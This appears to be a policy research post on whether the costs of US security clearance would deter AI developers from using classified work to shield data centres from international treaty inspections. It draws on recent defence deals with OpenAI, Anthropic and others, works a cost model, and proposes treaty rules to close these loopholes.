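GAO's figure of about 5,000 access-elsewhere facilities, or 40% of all cleared facilities, may be too low. It counts only those overseen by one DCSA centre, none of which have foreign ownership problems. When DCSA set up the centre in 2019, it had about 8,000 access-elsewhere facilities and expected the centre to handle up to 4,500 of them.

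The government also supervises these facilities lightly. In June 2025 the centre had 11 civil servants and 47 contractors, or one person for every 86 facilities. It did about 100 remote security reviews in fiscal 2025 and planned 800 to 1,200 for the following year. DCSA's regional staff criticized the centre in all 12 of GAO's focus groups, mostly for having too few people and doing little to reduce risk. A company that keeps its classified work elsewhere therefore avoids most of the building costs and can expect few visits.

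### OpenAI at Los Alamos

OpenAI has already put a model on a government computer used for nuclear weapons research. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, published in January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers from two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the computer. Los Alamos said it would move Venado to a classified network.

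In May 2025, an OpenAI representative apparently came to the laboratory with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of a model called o3, according to a passage from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) that van der Weij quoted on the forum LessWrong. By the end of August, Venado was running o3 on the classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The laboratory planned to use the machine to study how plutonium ages, among other things.

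The model runs entirely on the government's computer. The laboratories' researchers need clearances for classified work, and so would any OpenAI employee who saw their data. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many of its staff need clearances, but a company that hands over a finished model may need very few cleared staff. OpenAI could keep selling o3 to the public from its ordinary data centres.

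If a treaty exempted only the places where classified work happens, inspectors would lose no access to OpenAI's own sites, but they might lose access to Venado. That loss would matter because Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would cover anything more powerful than 16 H100s. If each Grace Hopper chip counts as one H100, Venado could in theory perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit for a training run, in four or five days. A firm could therefore hide a forbidden run at a government site, but only with the government's help, because OpenAI can't use Venado as it likes.

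### OpenAI and the Department of War

In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified use by the Department of War, the current administration's name for the defence department. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deployment that runs only in the cloud. The company won't install its models on devices in the field, where they might control weapons.

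OpenAI also keeps control of the model's safety software, including the classifiers that check how people use it. It promised to provide cleared engineers to help the government and to keep cleared safety researchers involved. This takes more cleared staff than handing over the model's weights, though OpenAI doesn't say how many. The agreement doesn't cover the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, which would need a new one.

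OpenAI doesn't name the cloud provider, so it isn't clear whose buildings hold the classified data. Its description limits how the government may use the models, but not where OpenAI trains its models or what it sells to other customers. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI restated the limits on government use in July, saying its technology may not direct autonomous weapons, carry out mass domestic surveillance or make high-stakes automated decisions.

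### The eight agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026, the department announced that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and the startup Reflection would put their AI on its classified networks. It named seven of them in the morning, and Oracle joined later that day, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* places the systems in the department's Impact Level 6 and 7 environments. An impact level grades how sensitive a network's data may be. Level 6 covers information up to Secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Level 7 is for more sensitive work. The models therefore run in environments that the government has set aside for classified data, and anyone who can see that data needs a clearance. The companies'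 ordinary products and data centres stay commercial.

Little else is public. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) reports that officials didn't say when the systems would start running, what the contracts were worth or which models would come first. In July, a *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* from Senator Warren's office (2026) complained about how little the department tells Congress and the public about its use of these tools. If American senators can't find out how large a company's classified business is, foreign inspectors probably can't either.

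Companies can also do a lot of military business without classified work. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved a version of ChatGPT for unclassified use at the end of August, after months of security testing. The Pentagon said in May that 1.3 million of its people had used GenAI.mil, its own AI platform. An unclassified contract to serve all of them would not exempt a company from inspection under a treaty that excluded only classified work.

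### Anthropic's classified work and how it ended

In June 2024, Anthropic said it was the first AI company to deploy its most advanced models on classified government networks. In July 2025, it and three other American AI companies each signed a defence contract worth up to $200 million, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Its models ran on classified government systems partly through the software company Palantir. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said how many of its staff held security clearances. Throughout this period, it also sold Claude, its main model, to the public.

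The arrangement broke down when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March, the defence secretary formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. WinBuzzer reports that Palantir removed Claude from its defence platforms.

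The courts have split on the designations. In August, a federal judge in California found that one was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other by two votes to one (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

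In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because the court has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. On 18 November, the government urged the court not to, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. As of early December, the court doesn't appear to have decided.

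CNBC asked the Pentagon's technology chief on 20 November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, and he answered, "Not for sort of war activities," according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The same report says the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after talks with the company collapsed. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which seventeen former national security officials pointed out that the Pentagon remains interested in Anthropic's Mythos model for its cybersecurity abilities. So the Pentagon may still find it hard to do without the company.

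Losing this work doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's commercial business much. The company went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, and Harris and Cho report a surge in public use of Claude after the dispute. This is good evidence that a developer's classified work can be a small and separable part of the company. The dispute also shows that a shield based on classified work can be short-lived, since Anthropic had been on classified networks for about 20 months when the president ordered agencies to stop using its products.

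### How much one contract could close

These companies' arrangements show that classified work needs to involve only a small part of a company. They don't suggest that the companies took the work to avoid inspection, since no inspection treaty exists. Under a treaty, how much of a company the work would close to inspectors would depend on the scope of the exclusion, meaning how much of a firm's activity the treaty puts off limits once some of it is classified.

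If the treaty bars inspectors only from rooms that hold classified material, a developer has to convert each extra hall of chips it wants to hide, so its costs rise roughly in proportion to the protection it gains.

If one classified contract closes a whole campus to inspectors, a developer with a classified enclave in one building could build five more data centres around it, train only commercial models in them, and hide them from inspectors at no extra security cost. The burdens of classified work would fall only on the enclave, so the deterrence argument fails in this case even if every claim about those burdens is true.

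The four methods give very different results under different treaty wordings:

| Method | Treaty excludes every site of a cleared company | Treaty excludes every site that holds classified material | Treaty excludes only classified rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared subsidiary | The subsidiary's sites | The subsidiary's sites that hold classified material | The subsidiary's classified rooms |
| Enclave in the developer's data centre | All the developer's sites | The whole data centre | The enclave |
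| Partner's cloud | All the partner's sites, and the developer's if it has a clearance | The partner's data centre | The partner's classified rooms |
| Work at a government site | All the developer's sites, if it has a clearance | The government site | The government's classified rooms |

If the treaty excluded every site of a cleared company, inspectors could be shut out of much of the American AI industry, even if no company had taken classified work to avoid inspection. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle own a large share of the computing power that inspectors would want to monitor, and in May each agreed to put its AI on classified networks.

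Excluding every site that holds classified material from inspection is better, since a developer's own buildings stay open to inspectors if the classified work happens elsewhere. But it would give a company that could easily have served the army through a partner's cloud a reason to build an enclave in its own largest data centre instead, to keep inspectors out.

Negotiators could also widen the exclusion by accident if they borrowed terms from the American rules. The eCFR text of the manual defines a corporate family as a company and its parents, subsidiaries, divisions and branch offices. A treaty that protected the "corporate family" of a cleared company would therefore also close the parent's data centres to inspectors, even if the parent had formally given up access to classified information.

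"Classified contract" would also be a risky term for a treaty to use. In the manual, it covers any contract that requires access to classified information, however small, even if the document itself isn't classified. The manual applies the same requirements to bidding and negotiation. A treaty that copied both provisions might let a company claim protection before it had won any work.

Even under the narrowest wording, a developer could keep its training code and logs on a single server in a small enclave, though it couldn't fit a large training cluster there. Inspectors could still count the chips outside and measure their power use, but they would find it much harder to learn what the chips had been used for. The treaty would need to require companies to keep records of commercial training where inspectors can read them.

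### Where confinement breaks down

Defenders of the deterrence argument can reply that no company separates its classified and commercial work perfectly. The two kinds of work often share staff and models, and classified data sometimes ends up on ordinary computers.

#### Shared staff

Few people understand a leading model well enough to fix it. If the army's copy gives dangerous advice, the developer may need the researchers who trained the commercial version. They would need clearances, and they couldn't describe the failure to uncleared colleagues, even if the commercial model had the same fault. OpenAI's promise to keep cleared safety researchers involved suggests that developers do need such people.

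Shared staff would be a heavier burden on companies that take classified work seriously than on those that mainly want to avoid inspection, because the burden grows with the depth of the collaboration. A company that redesigns its models with an intelligence agency would have to bring in many of its best researchers. But a company trying to avoid inspection can choose a simpler job, such as installing a finished model and answering occasional questions.

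#### Shared weights

When the government runs a copy of a commercial model, anyone who steals the commercial weights can search them for weaknesses in the government's system. Officials might want the developer to protect every copy more strictly, including those in ordinary data centres. Stricter protection would spread some of the costs of classified work beyond the part of the business that does it, and would give the government an argument for keeping foreign inspectors away from any building that stores the weights.

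The ruling against Anthropic shows how concern about a classified deployment can extend to the rest of the company. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate deployed copies of ClaudeGov, Anthropic's model for government users. The court still found a risk, partly because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A separate government copy did not remove the risk because Anthropic still controlled how it made the model.

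The designation also affected Anthropic's sales to other companies. Contractors that rely on its models for government work now face legal risk and may have to replace them. This harm is a cost of working with the Pentagon, since a developer with no defence business would probably have avoided the dispute. But the dispute was over how the military could use Claude, so a developer willing to accept the Pentagon's terms would have less to fear. A developer that badly wanted to avoid inspection might well accept those terms.

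#### Spills

Most of the 815 violations in GAO's audit were spills, in which classified information gets onto a system that isn't approved for it. The total is about one violation for every 15 cleared facilities, and the rate must be higher among facilities that hold classified material. Companies and DCSA had closed 576 of the cases, about 70%, by the end of the year.

An AI developer could cause a spill during ordinary work. An engineer who sees the army's copy fail might type the Secret question that caused the failure into the commercial version, to check whether it makes the same mistake. The question could then end up in the company's logs and backups, and perhaps in the next model's training data. The company would have to trace every copy and might have to take computers out of service to clean them. Losing a commercial training cluster for a few days could cost more than running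 the enclave for years.

That is a good reason to keep classified work far from commercial systems. A developer can reduce the danger considerably by using a government site or a partner's cloud, but it has to accept more risk if it wants to close its own data centre to inspectors.

But a spill might also help that developer delay an inspection. If a Secret file turned up on a commercial cluster the day before inspectors were due, the government could keep them away until the company had cleaned the machines. Even under a treaty that excluded only classified rooms, one misplaced file might close a large hall to inspectors for a while, and they would struggle to tell whether the spill was an accident or an excuse to keep them out.

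## When the costs would deter and when they would not

A developer that is thinking about classified work has to compare what it would pay with what it would gain, including any freedom from inspectors. The choice can be written as an inequality. A developer seeks classified status when:

**p·x·V + R > F + s·c**

The letters stand for:

- **p**: the chance that the exclusion holds and inspectors stay out
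- **x**: the share of the value at stake that the exclusion shields
- **V**: the yearly value to the developer of escaping inspection completely
- **R**: the yearly net gain from the government work, before the costs of classified status
- **F**: the fixed yearly cost of having the status at all, such as security officers and paperwork
- **s**: the share of the firm that is classified
- **c**: the yearly cost of classifying the whole firm, including the foreign researchers it would lose and the products it couldn't sell

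The left side is what the developer gains and the right side is what it loses. The deterrence argument works only if the right side is larger for nearly every firm that might want to avoid inspection.

### A worked example

This example compares two AI developers of the same size, using invented figures in billions of dollars a year. The compliant firm obeys the treaty, so escaping inspection would only save it some staff time and a few delays, worth 0.3. The violator is secretly training a forbidden model that could put it far ahead of its rivals, so escaping inspection is worth 40 to it, including the penalties it would avoid.

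For both firms, F is 0.05 ($50 million), c is 30 and p is 0.5. R is zero unless the table gives another figure. The value of F is not a low estimate, since it is about ten times what the largest cleared sites spent on security in 2017.

| Situation | Compliant firm's gain | Violator's gain | Cost | Who seeks the status |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Whole firm classified (s = 1, x = 1) | 0.15 | 20 | 30.05 | Neither |
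| The same, with p = 0.9 | 0.27 | 36 | 30.05 | The violator |
| Enclave that shields everything (s = 0.02, x = 1) | 0.15 | 20 | 0.65 | The violator |
| The same, with R = 0.6 | 0.75 | 20.6 | 0.65 | Both |
| Enclave that shields only itself (s = 0.02, x = 0.02) | 0.003 | 0.4 | 0.65 | Neither |
| The same, with the forbidden work moved inside (x = 1) | – | 20 | 0.65 | The violator |

If a developer had to classify its whole business to keep inspectors out, the deterrence argument would be strong. The violator would pay 30.05 for an even chance of protecting something worth 40, so the expected benefit of 20 would be less than the cost. It would go ahead only if it thought the exclusion had at least a 75% chance of holding.

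With an enclave, where only 2% of the firm is classified but the treaty closes all its sites to inspectors, the cost drops to 0.65. The violator gains about thirty times that, so the cost would not deter it. The compliant firm would still decline, because avoiding inspection is worth only 0.15 to it.

If the government work brings in a net 0.6, the compliant firm switches to taking the contract. Calling this gaming would be harsh, since the contract provides four-fifths of the gain. But the contract alone would have fallen 0.05 short of the cost, so the firm would have declined it without the shield. If the work brought in 0.7, the firm would take the contract even without the shield, which would then be an added benefit.

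A treaty that closes only the enclave to inspectors deters the violator if the value of what it wants to hide is spread evenly across the firm. But a forbidden training run isn't spread evenly, so the violator could move it into the enclave and the exclusion would again shield all of its value. The run might need an enclave much larger than 2% of the firm, but on these figures the violator would still gain on balance until it had classified about two-thirds of its business.

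### Why cost deters the wrong firms

Different numbers would change some of these results, but not which firm is deterred first. Both firms face the same costs, but the violator has far more to gain from escaping inspection. Raising the costs would therefore deter the compliant firm long before it deterred the violator, which is the firm it matters most to inspect.

Several leading developers already have defence agreements for ordinary commercial reasons, so a violator with a classified contract would look just like its competitors. If classified work brought in no money, only firms with something to hide would take it on, and inspectors could treat such a contract as a warning sign.

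The example may also be too optimistic about compliant firms. If the enclave shields everything, the status is worth seeking for any firm that values escaping inspection at more than 1.3. A firm with nothing to hide from the treaty could value it that highly if it feared theft. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 10% chance each year that a foreign inspector will pass its best training method to a rival, which would cost it 20. The expected loss is 2 a year, which is more than 1.3, so the firm would set up the enclave.

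That fear would be reasonable under the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification might leak sensitive information. They want challenge inspectors to report only what is relevant to the agreement, but they would also have the treaty's technical body pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. An American developer could therefore obey every limit in the treaty and still have a strong commercial reason to keep inspectors out.

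### Small firms that clearance puts off

The best evidence that the costs deter anyone comes from small companies. *Industrial Security as A Barrier to Non-Traditional Vendor Participation* (Astafan, Browning and colleagues, 2023) examines why small companies stay out of classified defence work. Its four authors, all military officers at the Naval Postgraduate School, spoke to seven government bodies and eight companies, then mapped the steps a first-time applicant must take. They checked the map with security experts and revised it several times.

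One study counted 11 major processes in getting a facility clearance, with instructions spread over four websites and 18 guides. Much of the guidance uses jargon that someone without a government background would struggle to follow. The study concluded that the complexity, the outdated rules and the need to work under larger contractors all make small businesses less willing to work for the government. Some of the companies in the network consulted for the study had given up on the process.

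Money was also a problem. Astafan and colleagues put a security officer's salary at about $86,000 a year and the rent on a 1,000-square-foot office at $456,000. The rent looks twelve times too high, because $38 per square foot is normally a yearly price in the United States. At that price, the office would cost $38,000 a year. The salary, the corrected rent and a $185 digital certificate come to about $124,000 a year, close to what small businesses with approved storage spent on average in 2017.

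A company with ten employees might well turn down classified work because of the $124,000 annual cost. A leading AI developer would spend more than that on five H100 chips.

The study also can't show how many small firms clearance puts off, because its participants came from a network of trusted contacts and were not chosen at random. The project's sponsor was a defence official who had heard small companies complain about the process. Two of the eight companies, MetaSCIF and Nooks, sell access to secure rooms, so they do better when other companies find it hard to build their own. Even so, the study is good evidence that clearance can put off small firms.

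More importantly, these companies wanted government contracts and weren't trying to escape inspection. In the inequality, V was roughly zero and R was too small to cover F. A leading AI developer could have a large V and R, and F would be negligible for it. The study therefore supports the deterrence argument for the companies that inspectors care about least.

### Firms that used secrecy to avoid scrutiny

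There appears to be no documented case of a company taking on classified work mainly to keep inspectors out. This is weak evidence for the deterrence argument, because AI companies have had no international inspections to avoid, and a company in another industry that did this would have strong reason to give a different explanation. Classification would also make such a case harder for journalists and courts to uncover.

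Companies have used other kinds of secrecy to avoid scrutiny. Kellogg, Brown and Root (KBR), then part of the oil services company Halliburton, had a contract to provide services to the US Army. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Contractor Improperly Blocked Release of Info* (2006) describes an audit by the inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction, which found that KBR routinely marked almost everything it gave the government as its own proprietary data, including information that didn't qualify.

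Because of these markings, the government had to withhold information it would normally have released. The inspector general called this an abuse of federal purchasing rules and warned that it could hinder competition and oversight. The contract was worth $17 billion, including more than $15.4 billion for work in Iraq, so the public had good reason to ask how KBR was spending the money. The audit's criticism of the markings' effect doesn't prove that KBR applied them to avoid oversight.

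The motives of one chemical company, Bayer CropScience, are much better documented. On 28 August 2008, an explosion at its plant in Institute, West Virginia, killed two people. The plant stored methyl isocyanate, the chemical that caused the 1984 disaster in Bhopal. The US Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, planned to discuss its findings at a public meeting in March 2009.

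Bayer told the board that information about the plant was "sensitive security information" under a 2002 law on port security. The label restricts unclassified information that could endanger transport. The board cancelled the meeting while it considered the claim, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy Shuts Down Briefing on 2008 Chem Accident*. Burton reports in PR Watch that Bayer claimed the law covered the entire 400-acre site because it had a barge dock on the river.

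Bayer stamped about 2,000 pages with the label. The board's chairman said no company had cited this law in a board investigation before (The Washington Times, 2009). He told Congress that the security issues the case raised could seriously affect the board's future work (Bresland, 2009).

At a congressional hearing that April, Bayer's chief executive, William Buckner, cited genuine security concerns but also admitted to a "desire to avoid making the controversial chemical MIC part of the public debate". In a fuller passage of his testimony, which appears in Control Global's *Bayer Cropscience accused of cover-up in House hearings*, he said the company wanted to limit bad publicity and avoid public pressure to store less of the chemical. Chemical Facility Security News (2009) adds that the company had considered using the label to withhold some MIC documents from the investigators altogether.

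The attempt failed. The Coast Guard, which enforces the port security law, cleared the information for release, and the board held its meeting two days after the hearing. By July a senator had introduced a bill to stop chemical companies from making such claims, according to SEJ's *Rockefeller Introduces Bill To Outlaw Bayer Chem-Secrecy Ruse* (2009).

This is the closest known case to gaming, but it differs from what an AI developer would have to do. Bayer was mainly trying to keep information from the public, not to keep investigators off the site. It could also stamp the pages itself, whereas a developer can't give itself classified status.

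In both cases, the companies used a form of secrecy that cost them almost nothing, so the cases show how companies may behave when the right side of the inequality is close to zero. Classified status is much more expensive, which is a fair point in defense of the deterrence argument. But an enclave that closes a whole campus would also cost little compared with what it protects, and Bayer's dock shows how a small part of a site can become an excuse for hiding the rest.

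Bayer's case also shows that it matters who rules on a secrecy claim. The company lost because the Coast Guard could reject its claim and had no reason to protect the company. If the agency had also wanted to keep the information secret, the board might never have held its meeting.

### When the government wants to shield the firm

A government that wants to protect a developer from inspectors can change almost every term in the inequality. It can raise p by defending the exclusion firmly, raise R by paying generously, and cover part of F by reimbursing security costs.

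The government wouldn't need to spend much to persuade a firm to accept an enclave. In the worked example, the compliant firm turned the enclave down because it would bring costs of 0.65 and a gain of only 0.15. A contract with a net gain of just over 0.5 would change its decision. If the government also promised to back the exclusion, raising p to 0.9, a net gain of a little over 0.38 would be enough. The government would have to offer almost 30 to persuade the same firm to classify its whole business at p = 0.5.

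Israel's treatment of NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, shows how far a government may go to protect state secrets. WhatsApp sued NSO in an American court, where each side can demand the other's internal documents before trial. Israel feared that this could expose state secrets, according to Forbidden Stories' *Israel maneuvered to prevent disclosure of state secrets*. The government seized files from NSO's offices, then obtained a gag order that stopped Israeli media from reporting the seizure.

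NSO seems to have hoped the Israeli government would help it. According to Ynet's *'Israeli government took extraordinary measures to frustrate lawsuit'*, which summarizes the Guardian's reporting on leaked emails, one of NSO's lawyers asked whether the government was going to "rescue" the company. A lawyer for Israel appears to have answered that the government was very concerned about what the court process might reveal and was considering its options. Senior officials had apparently met NSO's representatives the day after WhatsApp requested the documents.

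Much of this account depends on leaked files. Amnesty International's *Israel's attempt to sway WhatsApp case casts doubt on its ability* (2024) says that its security lab used forensic analysis to verify some of them, but does not say that it verified them all. A lawsuit also differs from a treaty inspection, which a government would have agreed to in advance. But the case makes it easier to believe that a government would keep a company's records from foreigners. Israel could do this by seizing the files, without asking NSO to build a secure room or take on a new contract. If a government is willing to seize files, the cost of classified status to the company hardly matters.

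The United States has also preferred secrecy in its dealings with AI developers. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary process for the government to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. In August, the White House went over the resulting framework with leading companies but didn't plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Even American allies outside the process wouldn't know the details.

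Axios reports that the order requires tests of models' hacking abilities to be classified. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, says only that the tests may be classified. In her account, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the process covers, and the government keeps submitted models in high-security environments where even the developer's employees may have limited access.

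A process like this could create classified information about a developer's main commercial model even if the developer had no defence contract. If a treaty exempted every site that held classified material from inspection, a developer might be able to refuse inspection because it had a copy of its own test results. It would have taken on little extra burden to get this exemption, since it had submitted the model for other reasons.

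Nothing in these reports suggests that the White House designed the framework with foreign inspectors in mind. Some American politicians dislike the secrecy. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a rival bill, has said that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

Governments also have reasons to limit exclusions. If the United States could close a whole campus to inspectors because of one classified room, China could do the same, and American inspectors would lose access to the sites they most wanted to see. This is probably the strongest reason against a broad exclusion, and it doesn't depend on costs to companies. It is weaker when a government thinks its own developers are ahead and that inspection would hurt them more than it would help the government learn about the other side.

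### When strict security becomes a normal expense

A developer would weigh only what classified status would cost it beyond what it would spend anyway. A developer that already vets its staff and guards its data centres against foreign spies would have to change less to meet the government's rules.

Many experts want developers to move in this direction. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. The leaders' top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. The report also calls for the government to share classified threat intelligence with developers, for public investment in security that companies can't justify commercially, and for vetting of people with access to sensitive AI capabilities.

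Government help with security would reduce the extra cost of classified work. A developer that receives classified intelligence about hackers must already have some cleared staff to read it. If the public pays for stronger data centres, the developer has less left to build before a hall can be approved for classified work. Memorandum 11 already offers willing companies some of this help.

But these are mostly plans. Gekker and colleagues say that governments and AI companies have yet to adopt systematic security practices, so the extra cost may still be high. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from the recommendations. They disclose this, and independent reviewers checked the paper with the conflict in mind.

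It also matters which part of the cost would fall. Suppose classifying the whole firm would cost 30, with 6 for buildings, computers and guards, and 24 for lost researchers and lost sales. If the developer was going to spend the 6 anyway, c falls to 24. That is still more than the violator's gain of 20, so the cost of full classification still deters the violator.

The result changes if the developer has also stopped using foreign researchers on its main models, whether to prevent theft or because of an export control like the June directive. If this accounts for another 12, c falls to 12. Classifying the whole firm would then cost the violator 12.05, and it would gain 20. The compliant firm would gain only 0.15, so it would still have no reason to classify.

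Under a treaty that lets a small enclave shield everything, falling costs make little difference, because the violator's cost is already 0.65 against a gain of 20. Falling costs matter more under a narrow treaty that makes developers classify whatever they want to hide. If negotiators relied on high costs to discourage such hiding, the treaty might get weaker every year as developers improved their security for legitimate reasons.

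Smaller firms are getting cheaper options too. Nooks rents out ready-made classified workspaces, and MetaSCIF offers classified computing as a service. Astafan and colleagues describe a pilot programme at DARPA, the defence department's research agency, that sponsors innovative small companies for facility clearances and gives them access to shared classified rooms and networks. Companies in the programme avoid much of the fixed cost that deters other small companies.

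### Treaty rules that keep the shield in proportion to the cost

Negotiators can't do much about what a company pays for an alarm or loses by moving its foreign researchers, but they have far more control over how much of the company an exclusion closes to inspectors and how likely that exclusion is to hold.

Treaty drafters should start by limiting the exclusion from inspection to information that a government has formally classified. A treaty that also protected "sensitive" or "proprietary" information would invite companies to apply those labels themselves, as KBR and Bayer did. If classification requires an official decision, the developer at least has to persuade an official, although that won't help much if the official also wants to keep inspectors out.

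The exclusion should also cover individual rooms rather than whole companies or sites. In the worked example, this reduced the violator's gain from 20 to 0.4. But the rule works only if the forbidden training run stays outside the excluded rooms, so the treaty also has to stop developers from moving it inside.

#### Limiting what an excluded room can do

The simplest way to keep developers from hiding large training runs is to limit the computing power in rooms that inspectors can't enter. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. They calculate that such a cluster would take about two years to reach the draft's limit on training runs. A run ten times larger would take about twenty years. If excluded rooms could hold no more than 16 H100s, a developer could keep classified documents and run modest models there, but it couldn't hide a large training run.

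The armed forces would surely object, since they want to use powerful models on classified networks, and a computer like Venado is far above the limit. A compromise would allow larger classified clusters that can run models but can't easily train them. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body restrict those connections. Inspectors could therefore check the network cables before any classified data arrived, then monitor the hall's power use and data traffic from outside.

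This might stop working if researchers learned to train models over slow connections. The draft bans research on training methods that would let developers work outside monitored facilities, partly for this reason. Inspectors would also have difficulty making sure that nobody replaced the cables later, so they might need tamper-proof seals or cameras that show only the network equipment.

#### Making changes visible

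A developer could still wait until the treaty was in force and then turn a commercial hall into a classified one. The draft treaty requires governments to give at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the technical body must approve the move. But a developer could avoid this rule by leaving its chips where they are and having the government approve the hall for classified work. Negotiators should therefore extend the rule to cover changes in a hall's status, so that inspectors can count the chips and check the recent training records before they lose access.

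This would also help with spills. If the government said a classified file had turned up on a commercial cluster, inspectors could seal the cluster and require the operator to keep it off until the cleanup was finished. A developer would lose a few days of computing to a genuine spill, but if it had invented the spill to hide a training run, it would have to stop the run.

#### Making the exclusion less reliable for violators

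Whistleblowers can lower the chance that an exclusion protects a violation. Under the draft, governments must protect and offer asylum to people who report violations in good faith. The draft also voids contract terms that forbid such reports. A violator would then have to trust both the government and everyone in the enclave to keep the secret.

The draft is unclear about whether this covers the nondisclosure agreements that cleared employees sign with the American government. A government is unlikely to let employees give classified information to a foreign inspector whenever they think it reveals a violation. It might accept a narrower rule that lets them report the size and purpose of a training run, but not the military data it used.

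If inspectors kept commercial methods secret, compliant developers would have less reason to use classified work to avoid inspection, but violators would have as much reason as before. To protect those methods, negotiators could have the technical body report only whether a training run met the limits, unless it found signs of a violation. The two governments might not trust a body that withheld the details, though. The draft gives them full access because each will want to reach its own conclusions.

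#### Making the government pay

None of these rules would burden a government much if it wanted to shield a favourite developer. Negotiators could change that by giving each country a fixed allowance of computing power exempt from inspection, perhaps 1% of its declared chips. The government would have to divide the allowance among its armed forces, intelligence agencies and any companies it wanted to protect.

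A country with 5 million declared AI chips could then exclude 50,000 of them from inspection. If a developer wanted 20,000 for a secret training run, the government would have to take two-fifths of the allowance away from other users. Generals who had supported the developer's exclusion might stop supporting it if it reduced the number of chips they could exclude themselves.
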